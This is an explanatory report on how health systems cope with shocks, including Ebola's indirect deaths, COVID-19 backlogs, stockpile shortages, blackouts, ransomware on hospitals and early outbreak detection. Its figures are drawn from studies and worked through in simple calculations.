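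When Ebola struck, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had too little data on deaths from other causes to attempt even this calculation. Wilhelm and Helleringer (2019) report in *Utilization of non-Ebola health care services during Ebola outbreaks* that nobody measured the indirect toll. Clinic records are a poor substitute. *The effect of Ebola virus disease on maternal health service utilisation*, a review, includes a study in which recorded maternal deaths fell from 155 among 48,864 live births before Ebola to 73 among 30,781 during it, a quarter fewer per birth. Childbirth is unlikely to have become safer during the epidemic. More probably, women with complications died at home, or clinics stopped reporting. Most published estimates of indirect deaths therefore come from models.

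### Health workers and patients in the Ebola epidemic

The Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016 caused 28,616 known cases and 11,310 deaths, almost all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Ebola spreads through body fluids, so it is especially dangerous to people who care for the sick. In Guinea in 2014, health workers caught it at 42.2 times the rate of everyone else, according to *Ebola Virus Disease in Health Care Workers*. WHO's *Health worker Ebola infections in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone* covers 815 health workers infected up to March 2015, including cleaners, drivers and burial teams. Two-thirds of those whose outcome was known died.

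The loss was worst among clinical staff. The World Bank's *Disproportionate deaths among health care workers from Ebola* (2015) reports that by May 2015 Ebola had killed 8.07% of Liberia's doctors, nurses and midwives, compared with 0.11% of its population. Liberia had few doctors and lost a tenth of them. The share of doctors, nurses and midwives killed was 6.85% in Sierra Leone and 1.45% in Guinea.

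Wilhelm and Helleringer pooled 235 estimates from 22 studies and found that the use of ordinary health services fell by 18% on average during Ebola outbreaks. Inpatient care fell by 44% and births in health facilities by 28%. Overall use barely changed where there were fewer than 0.5 new Ebola cases a week per 100,000 people, but fell by 28% where there were at least 2.5, so Ebola probably caused the decline. The 18% is probably too high, though, because researchers tend to study and publish the worst cases. In studies of more than 50 facilities, the average fall was 9.5%. Some hospitals had much larger falls. Child admissions for malaria fell by 80% at one in Sierra Leone, according to *Effects of the West Africa Ebola Virus Disease on Health-Care Utilization*.

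It matters whether patients stayed away or clinics stopped working, because a ministry can hire staff faster than it can win back trust. Jones, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *‘Women and babies are dying but not of Ebola’*, collected monthly records from 78 facilities across Sierra Leone. The number of qualified staff and the availability of blood transfusions and caesarean sections held steady, but antenatal visits fell by 18% and births in the facilities by 11%. Among the women who still came, maternal deaths per birth rose by 34% and stillbirths by 24%.

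Fear explains much of the fall in attendance. The higher death rates have several possible causes. Women may have put off coming until they were in serious trouble, or those with easy pregnancies may have stayed at home, so that the women who did come were at higher risk on average. Staff may also have been slower to help, since bleeding in pregnancy can look like Ebola, and a woman isolated until her test result comes back may not get obstetric care in time. The records show only whether a service was available in principle, so they can miss serious gaps in care. *Understanding cause of stillbirth* describes a hospital that offered maternity care only in the daytime during the epidemic. Each evening it sent women in labour home and told them to return in the morning if they hadn't given birth.

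### Modelled deaths from malaria, HIV and tuberculosis

Parpia and colleagues built a model for each disease, adjusted it to match deaths before the epidemic, and then simulated a 50% cut in treatment from June 2014 to March 2015. They based the 50% figure on reports from the three countries, not on measurements. They counted only the groups at highest risk: children under five for malaria, people aged 15 to 49 for HIV, and people with active tuberculosis.

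| Country | Reported Ebola deaths to 8 March 2015 | Extra malaria deaths | Extra HIV deaths | Extra tuberculosis deaths | Total extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 2,170 | 4,275 | 713 | 1,281 | 6,269 |
| Liberia | 4,162 | 788 | 155 | 592 | 1,535 |
| Sierra Leone | 3,629 | 1,755 | 223 | 841 | 2,819 |

The extra deaths add up to 10,623, slightly more than the 9,961 from Ebola. But the total depends heavily on the assumption that treatment fell by half. If it had fallen by only a tenth, the same model gives about 3,050 extra deaths. The measured declines suggest that a half is too much for most services, though it may be about right for severe malaria, which needs hospital care. In Guinea, a cut of just over 15% would have been enough for the extra deaths to exceed those from Ebola. Treatment there may not have fallen even that much, because Ebola was rarest in Guinea and service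 use hardly fell in places with little Ebola.

Walker, White and colleagues (2015) used a different method in *Malaria morbidity and mortality in Ebola-affected countries caused by decreased health-care capacity*. They fitted a model of malaria transmission to household surveys, then removed all treatment once Ebola had been spreading in a country for two months. This worst case gave 10,900 extra malaria deaths in 2014, with a plausible range from 5,700 to 21,400. Few of these deaths came from additional infections, so the estimate falls almost in proportion to the amount of care lost, and a 75% loss gives about 8,000 deaths. For a 50% loss, their model gives 5,200 malaria deaths and the model by Parpia and colleagues gives 6,818. This agreement gives some confidence in the malaria modelling, but it does not show how much care people actually lost.

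Untreated malaria also affected younger people than Ebola did. Children under five made up nearly half of the untreated malaria cases in the model, while children under 15 made up 14% of Ebola cases.

### Modelled deaths in pregnancy and childbirth

Sochas and colleagues (2017), in *Counting indirect crisis-related deaths in the context of a low-resilience health system*, used monthly clinic records from Sierra Leone's 13 districts from April 2011 to December 2014 to estimate how far visits fell below the earlier trend after June 2014. They used a national household survey to convert the fall into the share of women who missed each service. They then put those shares into the Lives Saved Tool, software that estimates how changes in the coverage of care affect the number of deaths. They estimated 3,600 to 4,900 extra maternal deaths, newborn deaths and stillbirths in one year, compared with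 about 4,000 Ebola deaths in the country over the whole epidemic. More than 40% of the extra deaths came from a drop in family planning visits, which led to more pregnancies and so to more risky births.

Much of this toll is projected progress that did not happen. In 2012–13, 74% of pregnant women made four antenatal visits. In the more cautious scenario, that fell to 67% in the Ebola year, but the model's baseline is the 90% projected without Ebola. The share of births in facilities fell from 57% to 56%, against a projected 64%. Counting lost progress is legitimate if the progress was real, and household surveys confirm that facility births had doubled between 2008 and 2013. But if part of the upward trend came from clinics keeping better records, the estimate is too high.

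A recent survey is consistent with a small absolute fall. In *Caesarean section rates and obstetric practices in Sierra Leone*, Westendorp, Mathéron and colleagues (2026) asked women about all their past pregnancies and found that home births were no more common during Ebola than before it. However, the survey recorded only 153 deliveries from the epidemic, and the earlier births go back many years, to when more women gave birth at home.

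World Bank researchers projected that the deaths of health workers would lead to 4,022 extra maternal deaths a year across the three countries after the epidemic, with maternal deaths rising by 111% in Liberia. They based this on a statistical relationship between the number of health workers and death rates. Sochas and colleagues call the assumptions "extremely strong and contestable", and it is hard to believe that losing about a tenth of a country's clinical staff would double maternal deaths. The projection also assumed that nobody would replace the workers who died, and the World Bank estimated that hiring 240 people would prevent the harm. Sierra Leone has since deployed nearly 2,000 midwives, and Westendorp and colleagues report that its maternal deaths fell from 1,603 per 100,000 live births in 2000 to 354 in 2023.

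Other effects outlasted the epidemic. *Paediatric morbidity and mortality in Sierra Leone* found that clinic visits for malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea had recovered by 2016–17, but that monthly measles cases had risen from 48 before Ebola to 568. Missed vaccinations are a likely cause. In Guinea's forest region, antenatal visits and facility births were still below pre-Ebola levels in July 2016.

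### Disruption and backlogs after COVID-19

COVID-19 disrupted ordinary care almost everywhere, but mostly less severely than Ebola had in the worst-hit districts. *COVID-19 and resilience of healthcare systems in ten countries* (Arsenault, Gage and colleagues, 2022) compared monthly service records with earlier trends in countries from Haiti to South Korea. Outpatient visits fell by 9 to 40%. Cancer screening, tuberculosis detection and HIV testing fell most, by 26 to 96%, but existing patients continued to receive HIV drugs. Child vaccination recovered fairly quickly, though catch-up campaigns may not have reached every child who had missed a dose. At the end of 2020, half of the countries still had substantial disruption. Some of the missing visits did no harm, because lockdowns reduced injuries and other infections.

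Early forecasts of the death toll were too high. In spring 2020, modellers at Johns Hopkins University published scenarios for poorer countries in which deaths of young children rose by 10 to 45%. *Healthcare utilization and maternal and child mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* later used records from 18 low- and middle-income countries to estimate rises of 3.6% in child deaths and 1.5% in maternal deaths, or about 114,000 extra deaths in total. Like the estimate for Sierra Leone, these deaths were modelled from missed services rather than counted.

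In richer countries the main worry was late diagnosis of cancer. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated in 2020 that a year of disruption to screening and routine referrals would cause about 3,300 to 3,600 extra deaths in England within five years from breast, bowel, lung and oesophageal cancer. The forecast is hard to check because cancer survival was improving anyway, and COVID-19 itself killed some people who had cancer.

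Services recovered at different speeds. According to WHO and UNICEF, the number of infants who received no dose of the basic vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from 12.9 million in 2019 to about 18 million in 2021. It was still 14.3 million in 2024, according to figures they published in 2025. Tuberculosis diagnoses fell from 7.1 million in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2020, but passed their 2019 level in 2022.

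Planned hospital treatment has been much slower to recover. England's waiting list held about 4.6 million cases before the pandemic and peaked at nearly 7.8 million in September 2023. It was still about 7.4 million in mid-2025 and above 7 million at the start of 2026. The list had already been growing for years before the pandemic, so the pandemic did not cause all of the increase. A backlog shrinks only if hospitals treat more patients than join the list. A hospital that receives 1,000 new cases a month and treats 1,020 would take 150 months to clear a backlog of 3,000.

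### Keeping ordinary care open

The best evidence is for longer prescriptions. Before COVID-19, randomised trials in southern Africa had found that HIV patients who collected three or six months of drugs at a time stayed in treatment at least as well as those who collected them more often. Many countries extended the practice in 2020, which may help explain why HIV treatment held up while testing fell sharply. Longer prescriptions work for stable patients with a known diagnosis, provided the pharmacy has enough stock.

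Trials of remote consultation, mostly from rich countries, also found that remote follow-up was about as safe as ordinary care in heart failure and somewhat better for controlling blood sugar in diabetes. They provide little evidence on new symptoms that a doctor needs to examine. Remote care also can't replace hospital admissions or care during birth, the services that fell most during Ebola.

For those services, hospitals can separate infected patients from the rest. The COVIDSurg Collaborative, an international network of surgeons, followed 9,171 cancer patients who had operations early in the pandemic. Lung complications affected 2.2% of those in areas kept free of COVID-19 and 4.9% of the others. The hospitals didn't assign patients at random, and healthier ones were more likely to go to the protected areas, but a difference remained after adjustment. The evidence for Ebola is more limited,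 but *Scoping Review on the Impact of Outbreaks on Sexual and Reproductive Health* reports that triage and isolation rules and mobile clinics were effective in Sierra Leone. Separation also depends on fast tests, because without them patients with other emergencies will wait in isolation for urgent treatment.

Community health workers, local people with brief training, can treat children for malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea near their homes. *A literature review exploring how health systems respond to acute shocks* (2022), covering 60 studies from fragile and war-affected countries, found that services continued locally where these workers received training, allowances and supplies. Most of the evidence is descriptive, and places that supported their workers well were probably better run in other ways, which could also explain why services continued. Unprotected workers can catch the epidemic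 disease and spread it from house to house. Sierra Leone suspended an established programme for this reason, according to MHTF's *The Effects of the Ebola Epidemic on Maternal Newborn Health*.

Another approach is to reduce the need for clinics. During Ebola, WHO recommended giving malaria drugs to whole communities, whether or not people were ill, and Sierra Leone did so in affected areas. Walker and colleagues used a model to estimate that three monthly rounds reaching 70% of people would cut malaria cases and deaths by 40% over the first half of 2015. Fewer people would then have a fever that staff could mistake for Ebola. These benefits would depend on frightened people accepting pills from the authorities who were isolating their neighbours.

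## Supplies, electricity and computer systems

Longer prescriptions, isolation wards and mobile clinics depend on deliveries of drugs, protective equipment and fuel. Most hospitals keep only a few days' or weeks' worth of supplies, because storage costs money and stock expires. When an essential input runs out, a hospital can't provide any treatment that needs it, however many beds and nurses it has. The inputs also depend on each other, since water pumps and computers need electricity, and backup generators need diesel delivered by road.

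### How long a stock lasts

The usual measure of a stock is its days of cover:

days of cover = stock ÷ daily use

A hospital with 90,000 masks that uses 1,000 a day has 90 days of cover. If an epidemic raises use to 10,000 a day, the masks last 9 days. Deliveries stretch the stock, so a fuller version is:

days of cover = stock ÷ (daily use − daily deliveries)

If the hospital uses masks at ten times the normal rate, its stock lasts 9 days without deliveries and 10 days with its normal delivery of 1,000 masks a day.

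Oxygen ran short in this way in Manaus, a city in the Brazilian Amazon. In January 2021 its hospitals needed about 76,000 cubic metres a day, and local plants could make about 28,000. No dependable road links Manaus to the rest of Brazil, so extra oxygen had to come by river or air, and patients suffocated before it arrived. Covering the gap for two weeks would have taken about 670,000 cubic metres, equal to 24 days of the plants' full output.

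### Britain's protective equipment in 2020

*Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's volume on procurement, gives the fullest account of a shortage. Officials had designed Britain's pandemic stockpile for a 15-week wave of influenza, and assumed that only hospitals would use it, and only for patients with symptoms. But the first wave of COVID-19 lasted about six months, people without symptoms spread the virus, and care homes needed equipment too.

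Much of the planned stock was missing or out of date. In October 2019 England had 21.9% of its target for aprons and 24.4% for gloves. In January 2020 it had 3.8 million masks, but officials expected only 1.3 million to be usable by April. In June 2019 expert advisers recommended buying 20 million gowns, but the first ones did not reach the stockpile until February 2020. Distribution was also slow because England kept its whole stock in one deep-storage warehouse in Merseyside.

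On 19 March 2020, government analysts calculated that England would use up its aprons and some types of mask in less than two weeks. In April, Scotland's national store held less than one day's worth of long-sleeved gowns and close-fitting masks.

The backup plan was a set of "just-in-time" contracts, under which suppliers would deliver more equipment shortly before hospitals needed it. This was cheaper than storing more. Officials checked every six months that the suppliers were ready, but when the government's purchasing company activated the contracts on 31 January 2020, the suppliers couldn't deliver. China made 40 to 60% of the world's masks, aprons, coveralls and eye protection. It needed them itself, and other governments were competing for the rest. Chinese export prices rose by between 32.4% and 1,252%, depending on the item.

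Britain eventually spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment, and Hallett judged that almost £10 billion of it was wasted. Better planning would not have saved all of that. In its accounts for 2020–21, the health department attributed £4.7 billion of its losses to the fall in market prices after the rush. Anyone buying that spring had to pay the high prices, but a larger stock would have let officials wait for them to fall.

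British factories helped, though mostly after the worst was over. A government team formed in April 2020 received its first British-made aprons 25 days later. Domestic capacity reached 30% of expected demand by July and 70% by December, but Britain never managed to make gloves. Hallett thinks the effort could have started up to six weeks earlier. Most of the firms have probably since gone back to their old products.

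A machine is also of little use without the supplies it needs to run. One Birmingham hospital trust received emergency ventilators that were "unusable as supplied" because they came with too few disposable parts. Doctors there warned that the model, designed for use while moving patients, could cause serious harm in intensive care. The government withdrew it within weeks.

Hallett recommends at least three months' stock for all health and social care, stored in many accessible places, with almost no expired items. She also wants contracts that take effect when a pandemic begins, and suppliers in more countries. The target is useful only if planners calculate it at pandemic rates of use, because three months' stock at normal rates would last nine days if use rose tenfold. In September 2025 the stockpiles in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were still below target, and some improvements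 in the government's 2026 strategy may not arrive until 2030.

### A flooded factory in North Carolina

The closure of a single factory can cause a national shortage even when demand is normal. In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene closed a Baxter plant in North Carolina that made 60% of the intravenous fluids used in the United States, about 1.5 million bags a day, according to the American Hospital Association's *Supply Chain Updates Following Temporary Closure of Baxter’s Plant in North Carolina* (2024). Hospitals use these bags of salt or sugar water to treat dehydration and deliver drugs. *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage* cites a survey in which 54% of providers had ten days' supply or less, and 17% were starting to cancel planned operations. Regulators allowed emergency imports, and Baxter rationed its shipments.

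If a hospital loses 60% of its intravenous fluid deliveries but uses fluid at the normal rate, a ten-day stock lasts about 17 days (10 ÷ 0.6). Using less can make it last much longer. *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage* (Johnson, Fox and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,847 admissions to the University of Utah Hospital before and after it began to conserve fluids. Doctors switched patients to drinks where they could, stopped drips that only kept a vein open, and removed fluids from the hospital's standard orders. Average use fell from 5.5 bags per admission to 3.5. With deliveries at 40% of normal and use at 64%, a ten-day stock would last about six weeks.

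Patients seem to have come to little harm. The odds of kidney injury rose by about 10%, but deaths showed no clear change. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect on deaths, since its estimates for the odds of dying in hospital ranged from 22% lower to 20% higher. Patients also went home sooner, which accounts for some of the saving.

Savings of this kind depend on how much normal use is unnecessary. *Post-hurricane fluid conservation measures fail to reduce IV fluid use* found no savings among critically ill children, who were probably receiving less unnecessary fluid. A hospital could not cut oxygen for ventilated patients by a third without deaths.

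### Stockpiles, reserved factories and more suppliers

The best protection depends on whether supply falls or demand rises. If five factories had each made a fifth of America's fluids, losing one would have cut deliveries by 20%, and a ten-day stock would have lasted 50 days instead of 17. But five suppliers help much less in a pandemic, when all their customers want more at once and governments block exports.

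A government can reserve factory capacity by paying a manufacturer to be ready to switch production. This capacity can meet a lasting rise in demand, but production takes time to start, so a stockpile has to last until it does. If the factories need 60 days to start and use is ten times normal, the stockpile must equal 600 days of normal use.

Stockpiling need not be wasteful. Most protective equipment keeps for about five years, so hospitals could use the oldest items in ordinary work well before they expire and buy new ones to replace them. The only extra costs would be the initial purchase and storage. Rotation works less well for items that hospitals seldom need in normal times, such as close-fitting respirators.

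| Measure | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | supply stops or demand jumps suddenly | runs out, and expires if nobody rotates it |
| Reserved factory capacity | demand stays high for months | slow to start, and needs raw materials |
| Several suppliers | one factory or country fails | all of them fall short in a global surge |
| Reusable equipment | deliveries are unreliable | needs cleaning, and staff must know how to use it |

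Reusable equipment deserves more attention than it has had. One durable respirator can replace hundreds of disposable masks, so it reduces the number used each day instead of adding to the stock. Workers outside health care could wear it too. In 2020 British laundries offered to supply washable gowns. They held months of talks with officials but, Hallett found, received no contracts.

A sensible plan would combine a rotating stock with factories that can start production before the stock runs out. Governments face a similar choice over vaccine plants, which are much harder to convert.

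### A long blackout in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and destroyed its electricity grid. Most residents waited more than 200 days for power, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*, and after a month only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had power again. About half of residents lost water or sanitation services.

Hospitals have backup generators, but these burn fuel constantly while running, and engineers usually design them for outages of hours or days. Dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, was especially vulnerable because each session takes more than 100 litres of purified water and most patients need three sessions a week. Dialysis centres in Puerto Rico ran short of generator fuel, clean water and working telephones, and some had to bring generators and filters from the US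 mainland. People at home lost power for their oxygen machines and for the refrigerators that kept their insulin cold.

Puerto Rico's government first reported 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria. Most deaths that the hurricane caused indirectly went uncounted because, according to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, Puerto Rico had not adopted the US procedure for certifying such deaths. A government-commissioned study later put excess mortality at 2,975 deaths.

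*Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change* gives a higher figure, 4,645, as do many other sources. Harvard researchers reached it by surveying about 3,300 households, finding 38 deaths after the storm, and scaling that number up to the whole island. Because they found so few deaths, their plausible range was 793 to 8,498, which includes the government's later estimate. One review of all the estimates arrived at 3,000 to 3,500 deaths by early spring 2018, so about 3,000 seems the most reliable figure.

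It is unclear how many of these people died because the power was out. Families in the Harvard survey blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted care, but that is only about a dozen deaths. *The impact of Hurricane Maria on Puerto Rico's health system* also blames the lack of a disaster plan, and describes how decades of public spending cuts had already weakened the health system.

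### Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's computers and demands payment to unlock them. In a hospital, it can cut doctors off from patients' records, scans and test results, and disable equipment such as drug pumps. The harm also spreads to nearby hospitals. The American Hospital Association (2023) reported that during a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more strokes to treat.

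*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best evidence on deaths from ransomware attacks. It links attacks on US hospitals to the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Among patients already admitted when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

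An earlier working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covering 74 attacks on 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021, explains the method. Hospitals can't foresee the date of an attack, so patients already in hospital when it happens provide a fairly clean test of its effects. The researchers compared these patients with people who had left the same hospitals in the previous five weeks. They then subtracted the same difference at hospitals elsewhere in the state, because patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker.

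The main estimate in that version was lower and less certain. The share of patients who died in hospital rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 21%, which is about one extra death for every 130 patients. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if attacks had no effect. In the 31 attacks that news reports linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care, the increase was 36 to 55%.

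Puzzlingly, deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital didn't rise. Some of the extra deaths may have been among people who would otherwise have died soon afterwards at home or in a hospice, or the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Ransomware attacks very probably kill some patients, but the published percentage doesn't give a precise count of lives lost.

Neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency cases, but patients admitted to them did not die more often. Spare capacity nearby therefore seems to protect patients well when only one hospital or chain is down. An attack on many hospitals at once, or on a supplier they share, would be worse. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. In June 2025 one of the hospital trusts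 confirmed that a long wait for a blood test during the attack had contributed to a patient's death.

### Nuclear war

In each of these disasters, undamaged places nearby or overseas could send help. A nuclear war would remove much of that help and produce far more patients. Doctors, nurses and large hospitals are concentrated in cities, which are likely targets. The journalist John Hersey reported in 1946 that the Hiroshima bomb killed 65 of the city's 150 doctors and wounded most of the others, and that 1,654 of its 1,780 nurses were dead or too badly hurt to work.

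In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that a one-megaton nuclear explosion in Detroit would leave more than 400,000 injured survivors. The area had about 18,000 hospital beds, and about 5,000 of them would have escaped serious damage, or about one for every 80 injured people.

The mismatch is clearest for burns. The United States has roughly 2,000 beds in specialised burn units. By a common rule of thumb, a patient stays one day for each percent of skin burned, so someone with burns over 40% of the body needs a bed for about 40 days. Suppose one of many similar explosions in a war causes 20,000 burns this severe, and every burn bed in the country is empty. The first 2,000 patients would fill the beds, and about 50 would then come free each day (2,000 ÷ 40). The last of the other 18,000 patients would have to wait almost a year, and most of the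 18,000 would die within days or weeks. Ordinary wards could take some of them, but those wards would soon run out of fluids, blood and skin grafts.

WHO concluded in the 1980s that no health service could cope with a nuclear war and that prevention was the only effective treatment. In May 2025 its member states asked it to update that work. The original conclusion is convincing for the cities hit, but some preparation is still worthwhile.

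Radiation from fallout, the contaminated dust that drifts downwind, weakens about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If the dose rate is 100 units after one hour, it is about 10 after seven hours and 1 after 49 hours. People who spend those two days in a basement or the middle of a large building avoid most of the dose, and many would not need hospital care.

### National grid failure and lost harvests

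A severe solar storm, a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere or a cyberattack could in principle shut down a national grid for months, though experts disagree about how likely this is. The solar storm of March 1989 blacked out Quebec for only about nine hours. Repairs would take much longer if many large transformers were badly damaged, because manufacturers often take two years or more to deliver a replacement.

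American hospitals commonly plan for 96 hours without outside help. After that they would need more diesel, but refineries and filling stations need electricity too. Water supplies and sewage treatment would fail in many places, so diarrhoeal diseases would spread while hospitals were losing the means to treat them.

Puerto Rico's toll of about 3,000 was roughly 0.09% of its population. The same share of the US population would be about 300,000 deaths. This is surely too low for a nationwide blackout of similar length, because Puerto Rico received fuel, equipment and staff from the mainland. A popular claim at the other extreme is that nine in ten Americans would die within a year. It became well known after a 2008 congressional hearing, where a congressman cited it from a novel and an official expert thought it was in the right range. Nobody has a good estimate of the real toll, which would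 depend mostly on how soon water, fuel and food deliveries resumed.

Smoke from burning cities or a very large volcanic eruption could dim the sun for years and ruin harvests. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could starve after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These figures assume that countries stop trading food and that a great deal of soot reaches the upper atmosphere. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory has disputed the assumption about soot.

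The calculation used for masks also applies to grain. The world's stocks would last about 110 days at normal use, or about 220 days if harvests fell by half. Roughly a third of grain feeds animals. If people ate that share instead, the gap between use and harvest would shrink to about 17% of normal use, and the stocks would last almost two years. This assumes that countries share their grain, and China holds about half of the stocks. Hospitals can do little about a famine on this scale. They can treat starving children with special feeds, but only while somebody is still producing them.

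### Preparations that help in most disasters

The most widely useful preparations reduce what a hospital needs from outside. No single stockpile helps against all of these shocks, since masks, for example, are little use in a blackout.

Staff who have practised with paper records and printed drug charts can keep working through a cyberattack or a power cut. Solar panels, batteries and a well can supply a clinic's lights, refrigerator and water without fuel deliveries, though they can't run a large hospital. The Utah hospital adopted its conservation rules only after the hurricane, but hospitals could draw up similar rules in advance for fluids and for drugs such as antibiotics. Some treatments need very little equipment. A drink of salt, sugar and clean water in the right proportions, for example, prevents most deaths from dehydration in diarrhoeal disease. Keeping supplies in many places,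 including small towns, protects them from both floods and bombs.

In a nuclear war, these measures would help only outside the destroyed areas. In a famine, they would matter much less than food stocks and plans for sharing food, which are beyond a health ministry's control. Even for blackouts, few American hospitals can know how their generators would perform over a month, because standards require them to run the generators for only 30 minutes a month and four hours every three years.

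## Detecting an outbreak and slowing its spread

While infections keep doubling, a hospital fills its extra beds and uses up its extra masks within days or weeks. Slowing the spread reduces the number of patients who need them, and doing so is far easier while the outbreak is small.

If infections double every D days, waiting t days multiplies them by 2^(t ÷ D). With a doubling time of 3.5 days, a week is two doublings, so a government that acts a week earlier starts with a quarter as many infections. If its restrictions then cut R to 0.8, each current infection leads to about five in total, counting itself (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5). Starting with 40,000 infections would therefore lead to about 200,000 before the outbreak fades, compared with about 50,000 when starting with 10,000.

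Acting earlier can also make restrictions shorter. If R is 0.8 and five days pass between one infection and the next, infections halve roughly every two weeks. A country that imposes restrictions when it has a quarter as many infections needs about four weeks less to reach the same low level.

The calculation assumes that growth would have continued unchanged during the lost week. People often become careful before their government acts, so a delay does less harm than calculated. Much of the gain from acting earlier can also disappear if restrictions end while most people are still susceptible and the epidemic grows again.

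### How much transmission has to stop

If measures stop a fraction f of transmission, R falls to R × (1 − f). This is below 1 when f is greater than 1 − 1 ÷ R. If R starts at 3, measures have to stop more than two-thirds of transmission.

Isolating sick people can't prevent the infections they caused before they felt ill. Even if every patient isolated perfectly as soon as symptoms began, R (the average number of people each case infects) would still equal its original value multiplied by the share of transmission that happens before symptoms. Isolating the sick is therefore enough to make an outbreak shrink only if that share is below 1 divided by the original R.

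| R without any measures | Transmission that must stop | Largest share of spread before symptoms at which isolating the sick could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23% | 77% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 6 | 83% | 17% |

SARS, a coronavirus that spread to about 30 countries and territories in 2003, was mostly infectious after patients became seriously ill, and health authorities stopped it largely by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. For COVID-19, He, Lau and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about 44% of transmission happened before symptoms. If each case infected three others on average, isolating everyone as soon as they developed symptoms would still have left each case infecting about 1.3 others, and the epidemic would have kept growing. Contact tracing can prevent transmission before symptoms because it reaches people before they know they are infected.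 A pathogen that spread for months or years without causing symptoms would be much harder to stop.

### From a doctor's suspicion to a sequencing machine

Clinicians detect most outbreaks by noticing something unusual, such as several cases of pneumonia that no routine test explains. This method needs no new equipment and immediately shows that the disease can be serious, but it works badly when few infected people become ill. Doctors discovered New York State's 2022 polio outbreak when one young adult arrived at a hospital with paralysis. *Non-detection of emerging and re-emerging pathogens in wastewater surveillance* assumes one case of paralysis for every 2,000 infections among unvaccinated people, so the virus had probably already infected hundreds or thousands.

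A laboratory then has to identify the cause. The standard method, PCR, copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. It takes hours and is very sensitive, but the laboratory must already know part of the pathogen's sequence. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and laboratories abroad had working tests within days.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, derived a formula for how large an outbreak grows before a monitoring system finds it:

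infections at detection ≈ d × Rᵍ ÷ p

Here p is the chance that the system detects an infected person, d is the number of positive results needed to raise the alarm, and g is the delay from infection to result, measured in generations of infection. If 1 in 20 infected people goes to hospital, the alarm takes five positive patients, R is 3 and the delay is two generations, the outbreak will have reached about 900 infections (5 × 3² ÷ 0.05) by the time the alarm is raised. Detecting twice the share of infected people would halve that number, and getting results one generation sooner would cut it to 300.

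Liu and colleagues also simulated the first outbreak in Wuhan. They found that routinely testing hospital patients for dangerous families of viruses would have caught it at about 2,300 infections instead of 3,400, only three days earlier. Testing sick air passengers would not have caught it any earlier.

Far more time was lost after detection. A Wuhan doctor reported the unusual pneumonia on 27 December 2019, but Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that it spread between people until 20 January. At the growth rate implied by the simulation, infections would have multiplied more than twentyfold in those 24 days. The 7-1-7 target therefore covers reporting and response as well as detection. Countries aim to detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one day and complete the first response within seven more.

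#### Testing sewage

People shed many viruses in their stool, so one sample from a sewage plant covers everyone whose drains lead there, including people without symptoms. *High-Frequency, High-Throughput Quantification of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in Wastewater Settled Solids* estimates that PCR at eight Californian plants could detect the COVID-19 virus at about 1.4 cases per 100,000 people. This threshold ranged from 0.8 to 2.3 between plants and amounted to a single case at the smallest plant.

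Wastewater testing detects outbreaks later in large sewer systems because they dilute the signal. Wuhan's treatment plants each served about 650,000 people, and Liu and colleagues calculated that testing there would have found the virus at about 4,600 infections, later than doctors did. In areas with fewer than 480,000 people, it would have found the virus before doctors did, and the typical plant worldwide serves only about 30,000. The method is most useful for infections that seldom put people in hospital. It could detect a polio outbreak at about half the size the outbreak would otherwise reach before being noticed.

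A single high wastewater reading may be noise. Nauta, McManus and colleagues (2023), in *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance*, found that readings vary even when the number of infected people stays constant. Wastewater also doesn't directly show how ill people are. A ministry would be unwise to close schools on this evidence alone, but it could tell local doctors what to look for.

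#### Sequencing everything

PCR would miss a pathogen that nobody thought to look for. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this by reading fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Analysts can then search for relatives of dangerous viruses, signs of genetic engineering, or any sequence that becomes steadily more common. *Unveiling the global urban virome through wastewater metagenomics* reports more than 2,500 viral species in sewage from around the world, and the early detection in Europe of echovirus 30, which can cause meningitis.

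Detection is difficult because almost none of the fragments come from the virus of interest. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, compared several sets of sewage data. When 1% of people caught COVID-19 in a week, between 1 in 4 million and 1 in 2.6 billion of the fragments came from the virus, depending on the study. Differences in sewers and laboratory methods probably explain much of that range.

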